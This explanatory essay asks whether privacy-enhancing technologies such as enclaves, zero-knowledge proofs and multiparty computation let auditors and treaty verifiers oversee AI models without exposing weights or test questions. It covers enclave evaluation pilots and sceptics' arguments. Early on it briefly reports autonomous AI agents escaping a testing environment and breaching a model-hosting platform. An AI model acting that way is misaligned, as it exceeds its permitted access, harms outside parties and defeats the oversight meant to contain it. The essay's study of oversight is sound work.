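# Whether privacy-enhancing technologies dissolve the trade-off between AI oversight and secrecy

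## The trade-off and the technologies said to remove it

Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let people run computations or checks on data while limiting what anyone learns about the data. Cryptographers and statisticians developed most of them with personal records in mind, such as medical files, bank transactions and census returns. More recently, researchers in AI governance have proposed using them to let a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government check claims about an AI system while the company or state that built it keeps its secrets.

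The proposal addresses a long-standing dispute in which auditors ask for more access to models and companies refuse, citing trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this dispute and illustrates its effect on oversight with a recent case. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of HuggingFace, a platform that hosts AI models. Three researchers then carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public from their report.

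In computer security, the *prover* holds a secret and makes a claim about it, and the *verifier* checks the claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies both terms to AI, where the prover may be a company or a state.

### What the verifier wants and what the prover hides

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that clients of a cloud service have no guarantee that the intended model produced a response, and that a large model is too big to rerun at home for comparison. An audit is also of little use if the company then serves a different model.

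A verifier may also want to know what the developer trained the model on. Training history can explain things that tests of the finished model cannot, such as whether a model is easy to misuse because its safeguards fell short or because someone trained them away. Training data would also matter if a treaty on military AI restricted the use of weapons data. The amount of computation matters because rules can depend on it, as with a ceiling on training operations, and because a verifier who can account for all of a prover's large-scale computation can rule out a big undeclared model.

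Oversight also concerns the model's behaviour, including whether it discriminates, deceives, or helps people build weapons. Anyone can test a public product for some of this. But as Baker and colleagues note, such tests miss systems that the developer runs only in private, and a dishonest developer might recognise the test questions and treat them differently.

On the secrecy side, developers guard the weights most closely. These are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training, and the original developer has no technical way to restrain what the copy does. Training sets and user conversations need protection because they contain information about people who never agreed to an inspection. Training code needs protection because it would help a competitor replicate the system.

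Methods are harder to protect, because a method can be described in a sentence. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Plans are also sensitive, because a rival who knows what a laboratory or a defence ministry will build next can prepare for it.

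Some of this may be pretext, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for auditors to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, also accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. A person with knowledge of the laboratories' past dealings said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. A non-disclosure agreement and some patience may be enough when the two are separate, but when they overlap, either the laboratory must reveal the secret or the evaluator must do without the evidence, unless some technique can extract the evidence without exposing the secret.

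### The oversight-secrecy frontier

The trade-off can be drawn as a graph, with how much the verifier can establish on one axis and how much the prover keeps hidden on the other. Every arrangement between them, from a press release to full access to the weights, is a point on the graph. The *oversight-secrecy frontier* is the set of available arrangements that can't be improved on one axis without losing on the other. Economists call this a Pareto frontier, and Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use that term in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* when they argue that PETs can expand it.

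Many real arrangements fall short of the frontier. For example, a company that has shown auditors nothing could let two of them read documents on its premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. That would improve oversight with little loss of secrecy, but the method is old, so the improvement would not be due to new technology.

*Moving along* the frontier means trading one good for the other. A developer that withdraws access to a model's internals and lets auditors see only its answers gains secrecy but reduces oversight. How much oversight is lost depends on the question being asked. Goyal and colleagues measured this by training small neural networks to perform audits with varying amounts of access, data and computing capacity. In tests on 1,650 small classifiers, data and capacity mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. But access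 to the internals was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who reports the model's response to a different input. Each question a verifier might ask therefore has its own frontier, and a technology could shift one without shifting the others.

*Moving the frontier outward* means achieving a previously impossible combination of oversight and secrecy, in which the verifier learns as much as before while the prover reveals less.

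Such a move may require more *money or computation*. Anchuri and colleagues say existing cryptographic proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, so they propose a lighter method based on sampling. These demands are visible, and better algorithms and faster machines tend to reduce them.

These technologies also require *trust assumptions*, things that must be true of a person, device, key or mathematical problem for a guarantee to hold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an example in which a state declares how it trained a model. Technicians rerun a small section of the declared training inside a data centre that both sides trust, compare the resulting weights with the declared ones, and tell the foreign inspectors only whether they match. The inspectors never see the weights, but the state that owns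 them has to believe that nothing will leak through the chips, the network connection or the staff. The paper suggests limiting how much information can leave the building and using on-site staff with little outside contact. These measures make that belief more reasonable but do not prove it.

A privacy-enhancing technology improves the trade-off between oversight and secrecy if the verifier can establish as much as before, the prover discloses less, and the new trust assumptions are no stronger than the old ones. This test leaves out money and computation, which need separate mention because a technology can pass and still require too much of either for anyone to use it.

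It can be hard to judge whether a new arrangement's assumptions are "heavier" than the old ones. The comparison is easy if it only drops one of the old assumptions. But if it replaces trust in an inspector with trust in a chip manufacturer, no common scale ranks the two, and the answer may depend on who is comparing them. An American company may accept an American manufacturer's word about a chip when a Chinese ministry would not.

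### Six techniques

Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) share a purpose but little else, and they vary widely in cost and maturity. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, sees them as a way to protect intellectual property when organisations share AI models, but its *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) adds that they are "not silver bullets". Six PETs appear repeatedly in proposals for AI oversight.

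A commitment is a short digital fingerprint that fixes data, such as model weights, without revealing them. The fingerprint usually comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A developer mixes a random number into the file, so that outsiders cannot guess the contents and check the guess, and then publishes the fingerprint. The developer can later open the file to an inspector, who recomputes the fingerprint to see whether anything has changed. This addresses what Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call the edit problem. Without such a check, a recipient cannot tell whether the sender altered a model after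 its audit. A commitment does not show whether the model is any good, or whether it is the one that customers get.

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls, which look identical to him, differ in colour. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

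The verifier learns nothing else because he could have written the record of the whole session himself. He knows when he swapped, so he can toss a coin for each round and fill in the right answer without the prover or any knowledge of the colours. A transcript that can be simulated without the secret cannot contain the secret. Cryptographers turn this into a definition. For every strategy a verifier might follow, there must be an efficient procedure, called the simulator, that lacks the secret but still produces transcripts the verifier cannot tell from real ones. Because the record could have been simulated, it doesn't convince anyone who was absent. To make proofs that anyone can check later, designers usually use a hash function to generate the verifier's random choices, which adds an assumption about that function. In AI, such a proof might show that the weights behind a particular fingerprint,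 run on a particular question, give a particular answer.

**Secure multiparty computation** lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A protocol is secure if a cheating participant can do no more harm than they could if a perfectly honest outsider collected everyone's inputs, did the calculation, returned the result and forgot the rest. The parties exchange messages that each look random on their own. Most protocols also assume a limit on how many participants conspire, and users have to trust that this limit holds. An auditor with confidential test questions and a developer with confidential weights could in principle use such a protocol to compute a score without revealing the questions or the weights to each other.

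**Homomorphic encryption.** Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the data before working on them. Homomorphic encryption lets the computer work on the data while they stay encrypted. The raw textbook form of the RSA cipher, which is not safe to use, allows this for multiplication. A small example encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Someone who sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, and 17 is the encryption of 8, the product of the hidden 2 and 4. A scheme that supports both addition and multiplication can carry out any computation on data without exposing them. Such schemes exist but are slow. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, says that an analysis can take up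 to a million times as long as on unencrypted data. Encryption alone also doesn't show that the computer performed the computation its client asked for.

A **secure enclave** is a protected area of a processor meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. **Attestation** is a signed statement from the hardware identifying the code it is running. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program as it loads and signs it with a key that the manufacturer placed in the chip. A remote verifier checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already approved, and sends confidential data only if both checks pass. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a case that would suit this method. A funding agency scores applications with a model and must keep both the weights and the scoring rubric from applicants,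 who could otherwise game them. If an outside company supplies the model, it may want to protect the weights as its property, while the agency may not want its rubric exposed to the company's machines. Enclaves run much closer to normal speed than homomorphic encryption does, and Baker and colleagues report that some versions of these chip features are already commonplace. However, both parties must trust the chip and its suppliers.

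The techniques above protect data while a computation runs, and differential privacy protects it when the result is published. It adds noise to the result to set a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect it. For example, a company could publish the number of user conversations that triggered a safety filter, with a small random error, so that the published figure would be almost as likely whether or not any one conversation was in the data. The privacy-loss parameter, ε, sets how close the two likelihoods must be, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The noise can mask one conversation and still leave the count useful because the data covers millions of conversations. Differential privacy doesn't help a developer conceal a single fact about itself, such as the computation used for its latest model, because that fact isn't one record among many.

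### Three firms and one average

A group can compute with numbers that none of its members can see. For example, firms A, B and C pay average salaries of 60, 70 and 80 thousand. They want the mean of these figures, but none will show its own to the others. They agree to do all sums modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits. Each firm splits its figure into three shares by picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to the figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

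| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Total (mod 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 412 | 873 | 775 | 60 |
| B's figure | 158 | 634 | 278 | 70 |
| C's figure | 907 | 245 | 928 | 80 |
| Sum that each firm announces | 477 | 752 | 981 | 210 |

Each firm adds up the shares it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums total 210, so the average is 70. Firm A has seen one share of B's figure. That share, 158, is a random number and is as consistent with a salary of 70 as with one of 50 or 500. IEEE's *What Is Multiparty Computation?* illustrates the same procedure with three nurses and their pay.

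The scheme works because adding the shares amounts to adding the secrets. Princeton University's *Polynomials and Cryptography* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes a more robust version that uses the same property. Each participant hides its number in a random polynomial and gives every participant one point on the curve. Any group of an agreed size can rebuild the total, and a smaller group learns nothing about anyone's number beyond what the total implies, however powerful its computers. If the agreed size were two, our firms could compute the total even if one went offline after handing out its shares.

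Even when every firm follows the protocol, Firm A learns more than the mean. The mean is 70, so the total is 210, and since A's own figure is 60, the other two must sum to 150. If A has also seen a job advertisement suggesting that B pays about 70, it can work out that C pays about 80. With only two firms, each could subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's exactly. According to Princeton University, no protocol that reveals the sum to both firms can avoid this.

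The example shows the difference between two kinds of privacy. The shares provide *input privacy*, which means hiding the data during a computation, but not *output privacy*, which means preventing the result from revealing the data. Trask and colleagues, who set out both terms, name differential privacy as the chief tool for output privacy. It would be of little use to three firms, because noise large enough to hide one of them would overwhelm the mean, but with three thousand firms the noise would barely affect the mean.

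Even if nothing leaks, a firm can still lie about its own number. Suppose that C enters 20 where the truth is 80. The shares work as well as before, and all three firms learn that the mean is 50. But C can subtract the false 20 from the reported total of 150, add the true 80, and divide by three to get the correct mean of 70, while the other two firms have only the wrong one. The firms lacked *input verification*, a check that the data fed into a computation are true and complete. An AI developer could cheat in the same way on a confidential safety test by submitting a tamer model than the one it sells.

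Before they adopted the shares, the three firms might have given their figures to an accountant, who announced the mean and kept the individual figures secret. With the shares, nobody has to see all the figures, so the firms disclose less, and they rely on software that each of them can inspect instead of on the accountant's discretion. If the accountant accepted the figures without checking them, the frontier has moved. If she checked them against the payroll, the firms now establish less, and the new method fails the test until something replaces her check. For instance, a tax authority could sign each figure, and the protocol could verify the signature without revealing the figure.

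## The case that the trade-off can be largely removed

Some researchers think that oversight and secrecy conflict mainly because people have had only crude ways of sharing information. Trask and colleagues made this argument in 2020, using medical research, energy meters and credit scores as examples. They call their aim *structured transparency*. The people concerned decide in advance who should learn what, when, and what they may do with it, and the system enforces that decision. Secret ballots have long worked this way, revealing the total while hiding each vote. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog lets a guard clear a bag without learning what is in it.

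### Copying, bundling and recursive oversight

Trask and colleagues trace the trade-off to what they call the *copy problem*, which is that anyone who receives a copy of information can use it for anything and pass it to anyone. Misuse may lead to legal penalties or public criticism afterwards, but nothing technical prevents it. A hospital deciding whether to send brain scans to researchers for one study therefore has to weigh the study's value against the harm from every other possible use of the scans, and it may reasonably refuse.

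The *bundling problem* makes each copy larger than it needs to be. A barman needs to know only whether a customer is old enough to drink, but her driving licence also shows her name and address. She can't cut out her date of birth and show him only that, because he needs the rest of the card to trust the date. Similarly, an auditor who wants one fact about an AI system often has to see a lot of other material to trust that fact.

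The usual remedy for both problems is a trusted intermediary who sees everything and reports only what matters, like the accountant who worked out the average for the three firms. But the intermediary knows more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge. This creates the *recursive oversight problem*, in which somebody has to watch the intermediary and that watcher needs access too.

Trask and colleagues propose tools for each problem. Researchers can avoid the need for copies by using multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption or secure enclaves to send their question to the data. A hospital, for example, keeps the only copy of its scans and returns an answer, which it can protect with differential privacy. Trask and colleagues argue that as these tools mature, a company will find it harder to insist that it needs a copy of people's data to serve them.

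Digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs address bundling. The authority that issues the licence can sign the date of birth electronically, and the customer's phone can then prove to the barman that it holds a signed date more than eighteen years in the past, without revealing the date or anything else about her. He would still need a way to check that the phone is hers, as he now does by looking at the photograph on the licence.

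Recursive oversight, in which auditors are themselves audited, calls for a combination of tools. An auditor could test a company's accounts for fraud without seeing them, and receive only the result and evidence that the test ran as agreed. Trask and colleagues call providing such evidence *output verification*. Because the auditor never holds the accounts, a second auditor would have much less to worry about. The parties can also divide control over the process among several bodies, so that none of them can change the test alone. Small organisations could then audit information that nobody would otherwise give them.

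The paper acknowledges that no single tool is enough and that some may bring new problems, such as weaker accountability, so it predicts a patchwork of technical, legal and social measures. It also concedes that the copy problem "can never truly be solved", because the tools reduce how much a recipient learns but can't stop the recipient from passing it on. The tools also don't ensure that the chosen flow of information is a good one. A company could analyse its users' online activity under perfect encryption, protect the results with differential privacy, and then use them to manipulate the same users. Similarly, in an inspection, the tools would enforce a list of harmless questions as strictly as a list of searching ones.

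### Applying the argument to AI models

Bluemke and colleagues applied the argument to AI governance in 2023, replacing the medical record with the model. A developer could satisfy every auditor by publishing its model's weights, but it would lose control of the model, and one company would have made a decision that affects everybody. Bluemke and colleagues attribute these problems to copying and bundling. They use Irene Solaiman's classification, which separates the model itself from the material needed to assess its risks and the material needed to replicate it. An auditor who can specify which of these a question requires does not need access to the rest.

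Ordinary technology already removes some of the trade-off. When a developer lets outsiders query a model over the internet, they can test its behaviour without receiving the weights, and the developer can cut them off. Bluemke and colleagues propose using privacy-enhancing technologies for checks that such access doesn't allow. Auditors could run approved computations on the model's internals, confirm which version they were testing, and check that the developer hadn't altered the audit code. A public registry could then list the approved versions, and the maker of an educational app could check that the model it rents is approved for use with children. A developer whose model runs inside a therapy app could check the answers against its safety rules without reading anyone's conversation.

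Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, conclude that the owners of AI systems can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for keeping researchers out. They accept that these concerns are legitimate, but argue that companies can now use privacy-enhancing technologies to answer researchers' questions without exposing secrets.

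Beers and Toner's evidence is two projects that used PySyft, a free software library from the nonprofit OpenMined. In one, outside researchers studied the recommendations of the video platform Dailymotion without seeing the underlying data. The other was a trial with the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the developer Anthropic. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks the center for early funding and support. Most of the evidence for the optimists' case comes from people who built or supported the software, though that doesn't make Beers and Toner's conclusion wrong.

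Beers and Toner also point out that in every deployment so far the owner could refuse any question. Owners could still refuse even if the technologies removed their reason for doing so, so Beers and Toner want legal protection for auditors against lawsuits and suspended accounts, and legislation that would make owners comply with important research they would rather decline. OpenMined made a broader claim in 2023, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on AI accountability. It argued that the technologies "can resolve this tension" between access for auditors and the protection of secrets.

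### The trial with GPT-2

The 2024 trial dealt with a case in which both the developer and a government evaluator have secrets to protect. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), stolen weights could endanger national security, which gives the developer a reason to guard them beyond the cost of training. The evaluator has reason to keep its questions secret because those that test whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon may themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and because a developer that sees the questions can train its model to pass.

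*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test for which Anthropic supplied the model and the AI Safety Institute supplied the questions and the code for putting them to the model. Each organisation put its material on its own server, together with a fake version in the same format, so that a researcher could write and try out the test without seeing the real model or questions. Both organisations then reviewed the code and the rules for its use, checked the attestation from a secure enclave on an Nvidia H100 processor in Microsoft's cloud, and signed their approval. The model and the questions travelled to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the approved code, sent the result to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down, erasing any remaining data.

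According to Beers and Toner, the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. In the participants' own report, drafting and approving the test with everyone on one call took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer and computation. The figures don't agree, but the machine was fast enough in both accounts. The participants put the enclave's slowdown at less than 5% and concluded that the human side of the process needed shortening.

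However, nothing in the enclave was secret. The trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's real models, and questions from five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's confidential tests. It showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it together, but it did not test whether either would trust the enclave with its real secrets. OpenMined later acknowledged that the trial had not achieved the central goal of protecting both sides' actual confidential assets.

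The procedure also had gaps that would have mattered if the secrets had been real. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. Beers and Toner say that a version for the largest models needs a lot of engineering, but that the foundational research is done. The participants were less sure, and warned that the timing of messages between processors in a large cluster might leak proprietary information about the model. They listed this as a problem that still needed research. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still thought such methods had to become significantly more efficient to be viable for frontier systems.

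### A trial with real secrets

In 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators use an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights it doesn't publish. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used questions from the industry consortium MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. These questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own confidential questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such tests "eliminate this compromise" between exposing the questions and exposing the model.

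The pilot mainly benefited the evaluator, AVERI. Google could already have protected its weights by letting AVERI query the model over the internet, but AVERI would then have had to send its questions in readable form and rely on a promise that Google would not keep them. Even an honest company might accidentally let such questions into its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues (2024) that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of the 31 models examined. The pilot gave AVERI a more credible score while Google disclosed no more than before. It did not widen the range of questions AVERI could ask about the model, since AVERI still tested behaviour by sending prompts and reading the answers.

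The engineers also had to deal with secret code. An enclave protects two parties from each other only if both know what its program will do with their data. This is easy if both can read the program, but a developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets, as may an evaluator's code for scoring it. *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each party black out parts of its code, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. Such a list is possible because even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which are public and reveal no secrets. Since no operation on the list can send data out of the enclave, the other party can accept code that it cannot read.

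The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini relied on Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them would have been too much work for the project, so part of the code was neither inspected nor listed. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also owned the cloud in which the enclave ran, and its services signed and verified the attestation. *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that evaluators must therefore trust Google more.

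The pilot probably protects against carelessness much better than a promise not to keep the questions would. The gain is smaller if Google is determined to cheat, because AVERI still depends on Google's code and Google's word about the enclave. The pilot therefore only partly passes the test of moving the frontier without stronger trust assumptions, though the remaining defects look like ones engineers could fix. It was also limited in size, since Flash-Lite ran on a single processor and the largest models need many. Encrypted clusters are the stated next step. As in the GPT-2 trial, legal agreements and code review caused more delay than the computation did.

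None of the seven steps in their procedure checks that the weights in the enclave are the ones that customers use. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, makes a proposal in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026) that would fill this gap. Developers would publish a fingerprint with every version of a model they deploy, and run their safety tests in an enclave that permanently records the inputs and complete transcripts. They would also place a copy of the model in escrow for release on an agreed schedule, for instance once public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. After its release, anyone could check the fingerprint and rerun the tests. Until then, proofs of inference could link the model's answers to its fingerprint.

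Tang hopes to achieve openness, privacy and security without trading one for another. The escrow still involves a trade, because the developer eventually gives up the secret, but only after the secret has lost most of its value. That may be a small sacrifice for a company whose models go out of date within a year or two. However, the public would get its full check only after the model was no longer the most dangerous one around.

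### Treaties between rival states

States have more to hide than companies do, and more reason to suspect each other. Harack (2026) nevertheless argues in *AI Verification* that if the United States and China agreed on a treaty to oversee AI, each could verify the other's compliance without either revealing its secrets. One state would run agreed code on its private data, and the other would see only the result, with assurance that the right code had run on the right data.

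Harack thinks this would improve on human inspection. An inspector who enters a weapons plant sees more than the treaty requires and remembers it afterwards. Programmers can write code that stores and transmits nothing except the agreed result. Both governments can read all of that code before it runs, whereas they can't examine an inspector's memory in the same way.

States have accepted selective disclosure before, with cruder tools. *Security without Dystopia*, an essay on structured transparency, cites the agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country let the other fly surveillance aircraft over its military sites, with limits on the cameras and the number of flights. Each also allowed a restricted number of visits to its missile sites and factories, and opened its silos to view from satellites. These precedents show that enemies will reveal chosen facts when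 both benefit. They are weaker evidence about software, because missile silos are hard to fake and each state could check them with its own satellites.

The technical plan comes from an earlier report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). It describes an ideal in which a state could prove that all its computations followed the rules while revealing nothing else about them. This would "fully address the transparency-security tradeoff", according to the report, though no real system will be perfect. The report proposes two approximations. One uses the enclave features that leading AI chips already have. The other adds special devices, which both sides inspect, to a data centre's network to make commitments to all the data that passes through. In either case, the state later submits the committed data to a neutral data centre, which runs agreed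 tests on them. A treaty could use both methods at once, so that a state that cheated would have to defeat two independent systems.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules about computation in data centres today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after such an effort. The network devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at large scale are unknown.

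The comparison with human inspectors becomes less favourable when the tests are secret. Harack wants some of them to be, for the same reasons as in the GPT-2 trial: a test may contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that knows the questions can prepare its models to pass. But a state can't read a secret test in full, so it has to worry that the test is really a tool for espionage. The 2025 report suggests "meta-evaluations", which would check that a private test does what its owner says, but allows that these may never be perfect. The list of permitted operations in *Double Blind Evals* is another partial answer. The 2025 report also leaves open whether automatic checks would be enough or people would have to step in when results were ambiguous. If they did, the problem of the inspector's memory would partly return.

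Harack is most optimistic about commercial systems. He says that the approach from the trial with Anthropic "could be applied at scale today", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the trial used public data and its successor used a single processor. He is more careful about state secrets. Chip companies designed their enclaves for commercial customers, and he thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on them against a determined attack by the United States or China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), a summary from the group behind the report, makes the same distinction. It describes the group as "cautious optimists" who believe that the technology already works on a limited scale for computations of low sensitivity, and that extremely sensitive ones will require serious investment in data-centre security. Harack uses a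 treaty between the United States and China to show why the technology matters, but that treaty would probably involve secrets that he would not yet trust the technology to protect.

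## Three arguments that the trade-off remains

Harack's worry about state secrets concerns today's chips, and engineers may one day resolve it. Other sceptics doubt that better engineering would remove the trade-off. Some argue that privacy-enhancing technologies only change whom people have to trust. Others say that the answer to a verifier's question is often what the prover wants to hide, or that companies and states refuse access for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. Most of these critics were writing about bitcoin, online advertising or mass surveillance, so not all of their points carry over to AI.

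### Trust moves somewhere else

The anonymous inventor of bitcoin described it in 2008 as a system for electronic transactions "without relying on trust". Schneier (2019), in *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, replied that users who do without a bank must still trust the cryptography, the software, the computers and the network. In practice they also depend on a few exchanges and on one company that makes most of the specialised hardware. Sellers of privacy-enhancing technologies make a similar promise. Barbereau and van Gend (2025), in *'Must Fix Trust'*, describe how these tools are marketed as "trust technologies" that reduce the need to rely on others.

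Schneier's point applies to a secure enclave. If a regulator sends an inspector to test a model, the developer trusts her to keep its secrets and the regulator trusts her to report honestly. If they use an enclave instead, both rely on the firm that designed the chip, the people who hold its signing keys, the programmers who wrote the test software and the operator of the data centre. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can't rule out a flaw or a backdoor.

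These technologies also rely on whoever wrote the statement that the system checks. Apple once planned, then dropped, a system in which iPhones would turn users' photos into fingerprints and compare them with a list of fingerprints of known images of child abuse. *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Murphy and Shrishak, 2026) says that the system met its own specification, but that Apple had not allowed for states that might use it against political opponents. A government could do so by getting fingerprints of other pictures added to the list. The cryptography would work exactly as before, but it would not protect users from whoever chose the pictures. In an AI audit, whoever writes the list of tests has the same power.

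This shows only that trust has moved, but Schneier also claims that it often moves somewhere worse. The new objects of trust are often single points of failure. An inspector who takes a bribe spoils her own inspections, whereas a flaw in a widely used chip could spoil every inspection that depends on it. People also have less recourse when something goes wrong. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, but someone who forgets the key to a bitcoin wallet loses the money. And most people are better at judging a person or a court than code they lack the expertise to audit.

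The move can also be hard to see. Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, gives the example of identity-based encryption. Normally Bob creates a secret key and publishes a matching public one, which Alice must look up before she can write to him in private. Identity-based encryption lets her use his email address as the public key, which is more convenient. But a central authority must then create everyone's secret keys, so it can read everyone's mail. Cryptographers call this authority the "private key generator", which sounds like a program, and their formal definitions treat it as one. Their proofs concern only algorithms, so a proof can be correct without accounting for the people who run the generator and could read Bob's mail.

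Defenders can accept most of this. BreakerMag's *Bruce Schneier is right about blockchain’s biggest flaw* agrees that technology can't replace human institutions, but calls the point "hardly a fatal blow". Trust can move somewhere better or worse. Rogaway himself notes that the inventors of a leading identity-based scheme showed how to split the authority's master key among several parties, so that none of them holds all of it. Chip companies can publish their firmware and pay for outside audits, though the 2024 paper on confidential computing says the returns on such spending are unclear.

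Trask and colleagues go further and treat the lack of recourse as an advantage, because if the cryptography makes misuse impossible, nobody has to rely on the threat of legal punishment. Whether they or Schneier are right probably depends on what goes wrong. A court can jail an inspector who leaks a model's weights, but it can't get the weights back, so preventing the leak matters a lot. By contrast, a regulator that discovers that a safety certificate is false can order another test. To do that, it needs a way to notice the error and someone to hold responsible.

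Schneier proposes asking how people could abuse the new system, and whether those abuses are better or worse than the old system's. He thinks public blockchains almost always do badly on such questions. But a privacy-enhancing technology could do well on them, so each one has to be compared with the system it would replace, and his argument can't show in advance that all of them will fail.

### The answer may be the secret

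The cryptographer Yehuda Lindell, whom Murphy and Shrishak quote, defines privacy in a joint computation as the requirement that "parties should learn their output and nothing else". This definition can't protect the output itself, because the parties ran the computation to learn it. Trask and colleagues' bomb-sniffing dog has the same limitation. It spares a traveller the embarrassment of having a guard search her clothes and letters, but it doesn't help a traveller who wants to hide a bomb.

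Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs and one state has exceeded the limit. Zero-knowledge proofs could hide its weights, data and code from the other side. But the state can't prove that it complied, and others will notice its silence. Arms-control negotiators and economists who study disclosure have long known about this problem.

Adding noise to the answer protects the state only by making the answer less informative. Suppose the verifier receives a yes or no that is correct nine times out of ten. If she first thought a violation was as likely as not, a "yes" moves her to odds of nine to one. In general, an answer that is correct with probability *p* changes her odds by a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*). The state can keep her from learning much only if this factor is close to one, which means that *p* is close to a half and the answer is little better than a coin toss. Differential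 privacy applied to this one fact caps the same factor at e^ε, so it has the same limitation. For a single yes-or-no fact, then, what the verifier learns is what the state gives away, and no algorithm can increase one while reducing the other.

Several answers together can also reveal a secret that no single answer would. Someone allowed to ask whether a number is above or below a chosen value can halve the range with each question, so twenty questions are enough to identify one number among a million. A state that would never publish the size of its largest training run could end up revealing it through a series of checks that each seem harmless.

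Optimists reply that a verifier doesn't need to learn most secrets. Keeping those secrets hidden while answering the verifier's question is a real gain, even if the answer itself still does harm. For example, a verifier could learn that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests without seeing its weights, which would be far more valuable to a thief. The parties can also agree on a coarser question, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit instead of how large it was. And if the answer harms only those who broke the rules, exposing the violation is the purpose of the inspection.

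That last reply is incomplete, because a truthful answer can hurt an honest prover too. A state that has trained nothing near the limit may want its rivals to believe it has. A laboratory may have found a legal method that makes its research much faster, and a regulator may have good reason to ask how much faster. METR ran into this problem at Anthropic. The argument is therefore strong for some questions and irrelevant to others, and its overall importance depends on how many of the questions that matter for safety have truthful answers that could hurt an honest prover.

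### Secrecy may not be the obstacle

The Open Data Institute's page *Privacy enhancing technologies (PETs)* presents these tools as a way to open up data that owners may otherwise keep closed because of privacy, commercial sensitivity or security. Some sceptics doubt that these are the owners' real reasons. An inspection can lead to a fine, a lawsuit, a delayed product or a bad headline, and an owner who fears these will not want an inspector, however discreet. Such an owner will still cite confidentiality, because it sounds better than fear of a fine, and can give another reason for refusing if engineers solve the confidentiality problem. The disputes of 2026 over outside evaluators bear directly on whether AI developers behave like this.

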